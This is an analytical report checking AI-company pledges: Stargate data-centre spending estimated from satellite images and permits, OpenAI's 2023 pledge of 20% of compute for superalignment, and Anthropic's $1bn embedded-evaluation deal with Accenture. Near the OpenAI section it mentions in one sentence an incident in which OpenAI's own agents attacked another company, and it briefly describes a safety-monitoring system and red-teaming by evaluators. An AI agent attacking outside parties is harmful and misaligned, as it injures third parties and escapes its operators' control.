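A five-year plan also depends on financing. The four companies' past annual forecasts provide little evidence about this, because until recently the companies paid for most of their capex with cash from their businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was −$2.1bn at Meta and −$9.1bn at Alphabet, which sold $12.4bn of shares and $28.7bn of debt. Amazon's free cash flow was negative over the twelve months to September, while Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6bn for the quarter.

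## The Stargate data centres: checking a money pledge by what was built

Stargate is OpenAI's name for a group of very large data centres its partners are building for it in the United States. OpenAI announced the project at the White House on 21 January 2025 and put its cost at $500bn. Stargate has no published accounts like Meta's or Microsoft's, so outsiders can't look up how much of the money the partners have spent. But satellites can photograph data centres this large, and developers need public permits to build them. Outsiders can use the photographs and permits to estimate how much capacity is working and roughly what it cost.

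### Who promised what

In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank described Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in new AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations. OpenAI and SoftBank didn't state how much each investor would contribute.

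OpenAI and SoftBank also promised to "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". Data Center Dynamics shortened this to $100bn being deployed "immediately", which is a much stronger promise. The companies committed only to starting at once and gave no date for finishing. The $500bn was an intention too, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, called it a goal at the White House, according to Fortune (2025). The four-year period for investing it ends in January 2029.

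Read strictly, the pledge is about money invested by the Stargate company, and it has gone badly by that measure. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, relaying The Information, reports that more than a year after the announcement the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centres, but lenders wouldn't back a company with heavy losses. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that they offered better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease. Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Stargate had become little more than an umbrella brand for OpenAI's separate infrastructure deals.

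A broader reading of the pledge counts anyone's investment in new American data centres for OpenAI. This is the more useful test, because OpenAI needs the computing power whichever company pays for the building. It is also more generous, because some of this investment would probably have happened without the pledge. Builders began clearing land at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, almost eight months before the announcement.

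### From announcements to building sites

The announced totals grew quickly. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Five more sites announced in September brought the plan to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400bn, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. A Michigan site then raised it to more than 8 gigawatts and $450bn over three years, Reuters reported.

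Less is publicly known about the money behind these totals. KTWB reported that Vantage, which is developing the Wisconsin site, planned to invest more than $15bn there. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500m into SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that is building a campus in Milam County, Texas. SB Energy will own the campus and lease it to OpenAI, which will control the design.

Much larger deals followed that summer. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a possible guarantee from Nvidia in July. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease could more than double the programme, but it is evidence of a plan, not of spending.

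### How megawatts become dollars

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates a data centre's size and cost. Someone checking a pledge can apply this method in five steps.

1. Find the site and count its buildings. Building permits give expected completion dates, air-quality permits list generators and gas turbines, and power contracts show how much electricity a site can draw and from when.

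2. Estimate *IT power*, the electricity that the computing equipment can use. Satellite images show the cooling units outside each building, and larger units with more fans can remove more heat:

   IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

   If the number of chips is known, a more reliable formula is

   IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

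   where 1.14 allows for other computing equipment.

3. Decide which buildings are working. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished for installing equipment, and longer if cooling or power is still missing.

4. Multiply working IT power by a cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI uses $38bn, of which $26bn is for servers and networks and $12bn for buildings, land and utilities.

5. Compare the date when each building started working with the date in the original plan.

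The fourth step depends heavily on what the gigawatts include. *Facility power* includes cooling and lighting, and at most Stargate sites it is about 1.4 times IT power, so $38bn per gigawatt of IT power is about $27bn per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI earlier gave $44bn per gigawatt of *server* power, which excludes the other computing equipment. IT power is 1.14 times server power, so the earlier figure equals $38.6bn per gigawatt of IT power, and the drop from $44bn to $38bn doesn't mean that data centres became cheaper.

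### Abilene as a worked example

Abilene is the only Stargate site with good evidence of working chips. Crusoe developed the site's eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The dates and values below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Buildings working | IT power | Estimated cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9bn | Images and Crusoe's announcement |
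| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8bn | State filing and images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6bn | Images and an Oracle post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4bn | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2bn | Estimate from earlier buildings |

The power figure is solid because calculations from two companies' disclosures nearly agree. Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which draw about 1.2 kilowatts each. Multiplying their total draw by 1.74, Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the server and other computing equipment, gives 104 MW per building. Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings is 103 MW each. Without these disclosures the range would be wider, because Epoch AI's six sources for Abilene gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

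The last two buildings are less certain. Epoch AI assumed that building 8 would take as long as building 3 had from a similar stage, and Oracle gave no date for finishing either of the last two. If neither was ready, the working capacity was worth $23bn.

The cost per gigawatt is also uncertain, and $12bn for construction may be too low here. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe's chief executive puts the cost of its data centres at $19.2bn per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with $9–11bn for a typical building without chips. Vantage's budgets for its two Stargate sites come to about $17–18bn per gigawatt of IT power. If construction costs $19bn per gigawatt, the total is $45bn per gigawatt and all eight buildings cost $37bn. A reasonable range for Abilene is $23–37bn, with $31bn as the central estimate.

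Dating construction by satellite can also go wrong. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that four buildings were working. Six days later it halved the estimate because an Oracle post implied that only two were. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked finished from above, though there were fewer cars outside them than outside the first two. Epoch AI was probably only about a month early, but its estimate of working capacity was twice the true figure.

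Crusoe finished the first two buildings in about a year, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. According to building permits, it began the next two in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026. Epoch AI gives a date of 23 May, which is about two months late, and Cleanview reports that they were still not online in June. The delay was therefore at least 17% of the planned twelve months.

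### The whole programme

The other large sites had no working capacity when Epoch AI last assessed them, between May and September 2026. These assessments come from *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

| Site | Work began | Planned IT power | Estimated cost when complete | Projected completion |
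|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 824 MW | $31bn | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | 1,400 MW | $53bn | November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | September 2025 | 857 MW | $33bn | December 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Late 2025 | About 1,750 MW | About $67bn | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | December 2025 | 988 MW | $37bn | December 2028 |
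| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Early 2026 | 902 MW | $34bn | Late 2028 |

The New Mexico power and cost figures are calculated from the amount of computing Epoch AI projects there, using the same ratio as at the Michigan and Wisconsin sites. A seventh site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a server factory and will probably have less than 0.3 gigawatts of facility power.

By December 2026, nearly halfway through the four years, the partners had working data centres worth about $31bn, or 6% of the $500bn. They had spent more than that, because they were also building elsewhere. At $12bn per gigawatt, construction at the other five sites in the table should cost about $71bn, so if a quarter of it was finished, it would add $18bn. Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre and arrive late in the project, so spending at this stage should be well below half of the total.

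The total is a bigger problem for the pledge than the pace. If the partners finish all six sites on time, they will have 6.7 gigawatts of IT power worth about $255bn, or about $300bn at the higher construction cost. That is 50–60% of the $500bn pledged. For these sites to reach the full amount, each gigawatt of IT power would have to cost about $74bn.

OpenAI evidently counts costs differently from Epoch AI. Its $450bn for 8 gigawatts comes to $56bn per gigawatt, which is twice Epoch AI's figure if OpenAI means facility power. OpenAI may be assuming more expensive chips, or including financing or replacement hardware. Industry executives' rough figure of $50bn per gigawatt is closer to OpenAI's. But unless the true cost is much higher than Epoch AI estimates, the pledge depends on sites outside the original group, such as the new 10-gigawatt campus.

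Power supplies could delay several sites. Vantage expected to hand over its first Shackelford building in late 2026, but a state filing gives February 2027 as the completion date, and Epoch AI expects the building to start working in August 2027. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that the campus did not receive a permit for a gas plant large enough to run it until 19 November 2026. An earlier permit covered less than half the power it needed. New Mexico's State Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the site there in March 2026, and Cleanview thinks environmental objections could delay the project by years.

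### Adjusting plans by the record of similar projects

People tend to underestimate the time and cost of their projects, even when they know that similar projects overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in 1979. They recommended starting a forecast from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the plan.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned this advice into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. As he describes it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), planners choose a group of similar finished projects, find the distribution of their overruns, and use it to adjust the new plan. The size of the adjustment depends on how much risk they will accept. For British railways, a planner who accepted a 50% chance of going over budget would add 40% to the estimate, while one who accepted only a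 20% chance would add 57%.

It is hard to choose which group of past projects to compare Stargate with. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) gives average inflation-adjusted cost overruns for many kinds of project.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share with overruns of 50% or more | Average overrun in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
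| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 16% | 14% | 109% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

The average overrun for IT projects is a poor guide to a typical project, because a small share of projects with very large overruns accounts for all of it. The figures imply that the other 82% finished about 9% under budget on average. IT projects are also a weak match for data centres. They often go wrong because customers change their requirements or new software doesn't work with old systems, whereas a Stargate site is mostly a building full of purchased hardware.

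The buildings resemble warehouses with unusually heavy cooling and wiring, and several sites also have a gas power plant. Developers put up several near-identical buildings on each campus. Flyvbjerg and Gardner credit this kind of repetition for solar power's excellent record, because builders improve with each copy. At Abilene, though, the second pair of buildings took longer than the first. Warehouses and power plants seem the best comparisons for the construction work, but they are little help in estimating the cost of the chips, which depends on what Nvidia charges.

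One can therefore apply the overrun only to construction, which is about a third of the cost. The total then rises by about 20% using the average overrun for buildings, or by 5% using the average for fossil-fuel plants. Treating all of Stargate as an IT project would add 73% to the total.

A cost overrun makes a spending pledge easier to meet, because the partners spend more on the same buildings. A checker who looks only at dollars spent would therefore count the overrun as progress, even though the pledged sum would buy less capacity. If $500bn was meant to buy 10 gigawatts, a 20% overrun would reduce that to 8.3 gigawatts and a 73% overrun would reduce it to 5.8.

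Delays, by contrast, directly threaten the January 2029 deadline. In Epoch AI's own small reference class, large AI data centres took a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to their first gigawatt of facility power. For Milam County, this pointed to about January 2028. Epoch AI moved its estimate to the end of 2028 because delays are more likely than speed-ups and the record is short. The caution is sensible, since a record of finished sites leaves out slow ones still under construction.

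Abilene took about 29 months, if its last buildings came online in November. If the Michigan and Wisconsin sites take 2.5 years from their start dates, their first gigawatts will come online in June and August 2028. A further delay of eight months, or about 27% of 2.5 years, would push both past the deadline. Abilene's second pair of buildings had a delay of at least 17%.

### When capacity moves elsewhere

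Plans for a site can fall through without OpenAI losing any computing power. OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but withdrew from the expansion, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. According to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the company had chosen to put the capacity in other locations. Oracle insisted that its wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement was on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). OpenAI also paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway, but neither counts against a pledge about the United States.

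OpenAI measures success by total capacity. It says it has already met its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But that figure counts contracted capacity, including 2 gigawatts from Amazon. 鲍 and 张 note that land, power and building shells will determine when contracted capacity becomes usable.

A fair check can keep two counts. A site count tracks whether each named campus is working, late, transferred or cancelled. A capacity count includes all computing power in the United States that OpenAI uses and that came online after the pledge, regardless of its owner or name. It should include each megawatt once, when it starts working. Microsoft's site beside Abilene, for example, would be a loss in the site count but would still enter the capacity count if Microsoft rented it to OpenAI.

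The capacity count should be compared with spending on buildings and chips, not with OpenAI's rent. Exame reports that OpenAI's plan to invest more than $600bn by the end of the decade exceeds the original goal. But that total is mostly rent and includes almost two years after the pledge's deadline, so it can't show that the pledge is ahead of schedule.

The two counts already differ widely. The capacity available to OpenAI grew by about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, and Abilene supplied only 0.3 gigawatts of that. An estimated 0.9 gigawatts more came online at Abilene in 2026, bringing the total to 2.2 gigawatts of facility power, worth about $60bn at Epoch AI's prices. That total may include some capacity outside the United States, and it leaves out anything other suppliers added in 2026. If they added 1.5 gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI's entire increase in 2025, the total would reach $100bn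 about two years after the announcement.

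## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute for safety

Satellites can show roughly how much computing power OpenAI has, but not what it uses that power for, so the company's best-known safety pledge is much harder to check than Stargate. OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, promising to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions.

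OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment to lead the work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, ran it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, and people who had worked with it told reporters that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping the pledge.

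### What the team received

The first detailed account was Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, based on interviews with about six people familiar with the team. OpenAI reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. According to these people, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including flex requests, although the team's share of compute was far below 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the flex refusals. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

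Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman then returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case the boardroom fight can't fully explain the shortage.

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs in the company. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI described this as folding them into its broader research arm.

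Figures for the team's share of compute emerged only in April 2026, in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article about Altman. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received 1–2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips, so the team's share of computing power may have been lower than its share of the chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

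Almost all of these sources are anonymous, and some of the four may be among Kahn's six. Former team members also have an obvious reason to be unhappy about their budget. But Leike complained under his own name, and the accounts agree that the team got far less than 20%. OpenAI didn't comment to Kahn. It disputed a claim in The New Yorker that it kept better hardware for profit-making work, but the quoted passage contains no denial of the 1–2% figure. The evidence for a large shortfall is therefore good, but the exact share is much less certain.

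### How the wording changed

Even in 2023, people shortened the pledge in ways that made it sound larger. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", leaving out the words "secured to date".

A year later, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour a commitment of 20% of "its computing resources". The Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published their letter, which also asked what steps OpenAI was taking or, if it didn't plan to honour the commitment, what percentage it was actually giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His answer on the pledge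 gave no figure for compute used so far. Bloomberg summarised the promise as 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", and NDTV ran the same summary, but Kwon had referred only to the resources OpenAI had secured when it made the promise.

| | Which compute | For what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | What it had secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
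| The senators' question, July 2024 | "Its computing resources" | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | At least 20% of what it had secured | Safety work across the company | Several years |
| Bloomberg's summary of the reply, August 2024 | "Its computing resources" | Safety-related research | Several years |

Kwon was right that OpenAI hadn't promised all of the compute to one team. In its announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said that many teams would contribute. But the announcement doesn't support his broader claim that the pledge covered safety in general. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. Counting that towards the 20% would let the company meet much of the pledge with work it was already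 doing.

His phrase "multi-year" also dropped the deadline. Under the original wording the four years end in July 2027.

OpenAI has never explained what "secured" means. It could mean only the chips the company was already using in July 2023, or also those that suppliers had agreed to provide later. OpenAI hasn't published a schedule either. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

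### A fixed stock or a moving share

The most important difference between these versions is the denominator. In a *fixed-stock* pledge, the percentage applies to the compute the company had on a certain date. In a *moving-share* pledge, it applies to the compute the company has at any given time, so the amount pledged rises as the company grows. OpenAI's announcement and Kwon's reply describe a fixed stock. The senators asked about a moving share, and Bloomberg's summary of the reply can easily be read that way too.

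As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total capacity then tripled every year. Over four years, OpenAI could do 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units of work.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
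| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

Under the first row's reading, the pledge covers a fifth of the work that OpenAI's 2023 chips can do in one year. Under the second, it covers a fifth of the chips themselves for all four years. Both are fixed-stock readings, and the third row gives the moving-share reading. The most demanding reading requires 40 times as much compute as the least demanding.

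The second reading probably fits the announcement best, because dedicating a fifth of one's chips to something for four years normally means using them for it for all four years. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promised compute was potentially worth more than $1bn, which also supports this reading. At the roughly $11bn per gigawatt a year that OpenAI was paying at the end of 2025, a fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts it used at the end of 2023 would cost about $440m for one year and $1.8bn for four. This is weak evidence, since prices have changed and the two journalists may have calculated their figure quite differently.

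If "secured" included signed contracts, the pledge would be larger. Suppose OpenAI had already arranged for 200 units in each of the later three years. The secured total would then be 700 units, and the pledge would be 140 units, or 3.5% of the 4,000. That is still far below 20%, because most of the later capacity comes from deals that OpenAI had not yet made in July 2023.

For the second reading, the safety share over the whole period is

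p × n × (g − 1) / (gⁿ − 1)

where p is the promised percentage, n is the number of years and g is the factor by which capacity grows each year. With p = 20%, n = 4 and g = 3, this gives the 2% in the table. If capacity only doubled each year, the share would be 5.3%, and if it didn't grow at all, the share would stay at 20%. So someone who expected OpenAI to grow slowly in 2023 would have had less reason to care about the words "secured to date".

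OpenAI has grown about as fast as the example assumes, at least in electrical capacity, which roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. A fifth of the capacity it used at the end of 2023 equals about 2% of what it used at the end of 2025.

### What was due after ten months

With the same invented numbers, ten months of first-year capacity comes to 83 units, so the reported 1–2% would be 0.8 to 1.7 units.

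| Reading of the pledge | Units due after ten months | Share of that received by the team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 4.2 | 20–40% |
| 20 units in all, mostly in the fourth year | 0.8–1.7 | Roughly all |
| 20 units every year | 16.7 | 5–10% |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 16.7 | 5–10% |

The delayed-schedule row uses the last possibility Kahn's source mentioned, with 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years.

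The table assumes that capacity stays flat during the first year and then jumps. If it grew steadily instead, OpenAI would have had about 136 units in those ten months, and 1–2% of that would be 1.4 to 2.7 units. The team's score on the least demanding even schedule would then rise to between a third and two-thirds, which still falls short.

To make up the difference, OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the compute later, or other teams could have used the rest on superintelligence alignment. On the least demanding even schedule, other teams would have had to use another 2.5 to 3.3 units, or 3–4% of the company's compute, which is quite possible. If OpenAI owed 20 units every year, other teams would have had to use 18–19% of its compute. No one has reported them using close to that much, and it would be odd for a company to give nearly a fifth of its compute to other teams' alignment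 research while refusing requests from its main alignment team.

### Whether OpenAI broke the pledge

The best argument that OpenAI broke its pledge starts with its leaders repeatedly refusing the safety team's requests for more chips. The team kept asking, so a lack of need doesn't explain why it fell short of its compute budget. If Murati did say that the commitment had never been realistic, the delay wasn't part of a plan to deliver the compute later. OpenAI then disbanded the team that was supposed to lead the work.

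People had also acted on the promise. Leike told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who joined or stayed at OpenAI because of the pledge could not get that time back if the compute arrived in 2027. OpenAI's stated goal was to solve the problem within four years, so compute that arrived in the last few months could hardly help meet it.

OpenAI's best defence is that it promised an amount over four years, with no minimum for any one year, and seven months still remained in early December 2026. It also planned to first build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and only then to "use vast amounts of compute to scale our efforts". Under a plan like that, low compute use in the first year and very high use in the fourth would be normal.

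Waiting also lets OpenAI keep the promise with a smaller share of its capacity. In the example, it could deliver all 80 units promised under the second reading in the fourth year with 3% of that year's capacity. OpenAI moved the team's members to other parts of its research organisation, which didn't necessarily end their work.

The pledge can be read as not yet due, but there is little sign that OpenAI was following such a schedule. When the senators asked what steps the company was taking, Kwon's answer on the pledge didn't describe one. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI failed to give the team the support that the announcement led people to expect. Whether it will have broken the literal promise depends on how much alignment research it has done since May 2024, which outsiders don't know. OpenAI would already be badly behind if it had promised a moving share, but its announcement didn't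 promise that.

### The records that would settle it

OpenAI must have most of the necessary data, since it allocates compute by team every quarter. To establish the total that the 20% applies to, a checker would need an inventory of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 and any contracts for later delivery.

The checker would then need to know how many chip-hours each project used from July 2023 to July 2027, and on which type of chip. An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so the checker would have to convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours. Otherwise, OpenAI could give safety researchers its oldest chips and still count every hour in full.

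Someone also has to decide which projects count. Project descriptions from the time would be more reliable than labels that OpenAI added later, because many kinds of research have more than one use. Methods for getting a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. Reporting separate totals for superintelligence alignment, other safety research, and day-to-day monitoring of models would help. Any written schedule from 2023, together with the team's requests and the replies, would show whether OpenAI had planned to deliver the compute late or had just not delivered it.

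With those totals, some results would settle whether OpenAI had kept its pledge. In the example, OpenAI would have broken the pledge on every reading if it had used fewer than 20 units on superintelligence alignment by July 2027, and kept it on every reading if it had used more than 800. If it had used 50, people would still disagree about whether it had promised 20 units in all or 20 every year.

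### What OpenAI says now

The 2023 announcement is still on OpenAI's website, but the company doesn't seem to have clearly restated the pledge since the summer of 2024. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment* attributes the words "committing 20% of our compute" to an OpenAI safety page as of May 2026. This is weak evidence that OpenAI restated the pledge, because ConductAtlas is a third-party tracker and the text describes the Superalignment team as if it still existed, two years after OpenAI disbanded it.

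OpenAI's recent safety statements are mostly about procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers monitoring, isolated training environments and reviews before each stage of a model's release. Later that month, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said the company's September pause in training had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but they did not name a share of compute for safety.

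The number 20% came up again in a different context in August 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on a new system for monitoring OpenAI's models. The system uses detectors that need little compute to screen a model's activity and passes anything suspicious to more capable AI agents. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this amount varies a lot with the workload and is added on top of the inference that OpenAI monitors, so it is not 20% of the company's chips.

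If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its compute, a 20% overhead would add 5 units to every 100, which is less than 5% of the new total. Even if it monitored everything, the overhead would be 20 units out of 120, or 17%. Monitoring is also part of running powerful models, whereas the pledge was for research into a problem that OpenAI said it couldn't yet solve. Monitoring might count as safety work under Kwon's broad description, but it doesn't fit the original promise well.

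The closest thing to a progress report measures staff time rather than compute. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the workweeks it recorded for safety and alignment research rose 77% from January to September 2026, through new hires and researchers who moved from other areas. Growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. But more staff doesn't necessarily mean more compute, since the Superalignment team had about 25 people and was still short of it.

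OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the company's restructuring. The group recommended eight topics for the report, including the staff and funding of the board committee that oversees safety. The share of compute used for safety research isn't one of them, so OpenAI could cover all eight without publishing the figures needed to check its 2023 pledge.

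## Anthropic's evaluation pledge and other measures of safety effort

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years. A sum in dollars is easier to interpret than OpenAI's 2023 safety pledge of a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", but it is still hard to check, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what it spent on such work before.

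Six days earlier, Dario Amodei had called on AI developers to slow down and had promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation. Its staff will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave (*red-teaming*), assess whether the models follow human intentions, and test the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, so that evaluators can watch models during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

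### Expecting and committing

The two companies described the money differently from each other, and Reuters, in a story that CNA published, changed the verb.

| | Verb | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "expect to invest" | Building capacity for independent evaluation |
| Accenture | "expect to invest" | "AI safety" |
| Reuters, in CNA | "committing" | Building capacity for independent evaluation |

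The word "committing" would make the $1bn a pledge, but "expect" makes it closer to a projection. The legal notice at the end of Accenture's press release lists "expects" among the words that mark forward-looking statements, and warns that such statements are not "promises that goals or targets will be met". So neither company would strictly be breaking its word if it spent less. But "at least" sets a minimum, so spending $2bn shouldn't count as a forecasting error. The fairest treatment is to score only a shortfall, as a missed expectation.

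The pledge's stated purpose matters more than its verb because it determines what spending counts. Under Accenture's wording, almost any safety work could count, and Anthropic might reach $1bn with the salaries of researchers it already employs. Anthropic's own wording is narrower, and a checker should hold the company to it. Even then, "building capacity" could cover fees, software, training for evaluators or free use of Claude, and Anthropic hasn't said how it would value free use.

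ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive. Anthropic plans to use other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work for other AI developers. Some of Anthropic's $1bn may therefore go to other evaluators, and some of Accenture's may pay for work at Anthropic's competitors.

### Whether the money is new

Neither company said that its $1bn comes on top of existing plans. Accenture already owned Faculty, which was testing models for leading AI developers before the announcement. If Accenture counts the salaries of Faculty's testing staff, part of its $1bn is money it would have spent anyway. Anthropic also used outside evaluators before September. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, according to the company's *An update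 on independent evaluators* (2026).

Embedded evaluation is new, though. If Anthropic spends the full $1bn on that alone, most of the money will probably be new, because its past spending on such a narrow category must be close to zero. On the broadest reading, the pledge covers all safety work. Past spending on that could be large, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the figure.

Adding the two companies' figures to get $2bn could count some money twice, because Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Suppose Anthropic pays Accenture $600m over five years, and Accenture spends all of it on evaluators' salaries. The companies could both count that $600m towards their own $1bn. If each then reported exactly $1bn, their total spending would be $1.4bn. Neither has said whether its figure excludes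 payments from the other.

Accenture also pays Anthropic, as the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers said in a published letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that standard. Anthropic says that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic affect how much independent evaluation Anthropic's money buys, but not how much Anthropic spends.

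In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71m in commitments over six months. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1bn is $200m a year, nearly three times what METR raised in those six months. METR takes no money from AI companies, so any of its evaluators working inside Anthropic would add only the cost of supporting them to the $1bn.

Nobody can check whether Anthropic has spent the full sum until September 2031, and early figures could mislead because a company that is building something up usually spends less at first. If spending doubled every year, Anthropic would reach $1bn by spending about $32m in the first year and $516m in the fifth. A first-year figure of $32m would therefore be compatible with the pledge, though it would leave more than half of the money to the final year.

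The evaluators may offer the best chance of a proper check. In its October update, Anthropic said it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as compute and training information, but would give evaluators deep access to its information. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It could in principle report how much compute goes to safety research without revealing the total, but Anthropic's update doesn't mention any review of safety spending.

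### The share of Anthropic's spending

The table compares $200m a year with Anthropic's past compute costs and its commitments.

| Anthropic's compute | Amount | $200m as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2025 | $7.3bn | 2.7% |
| First half of 2026, annualised | $17.9bn | 1.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | $39.6bn | 0.5% |
| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7bn | 0.3% |
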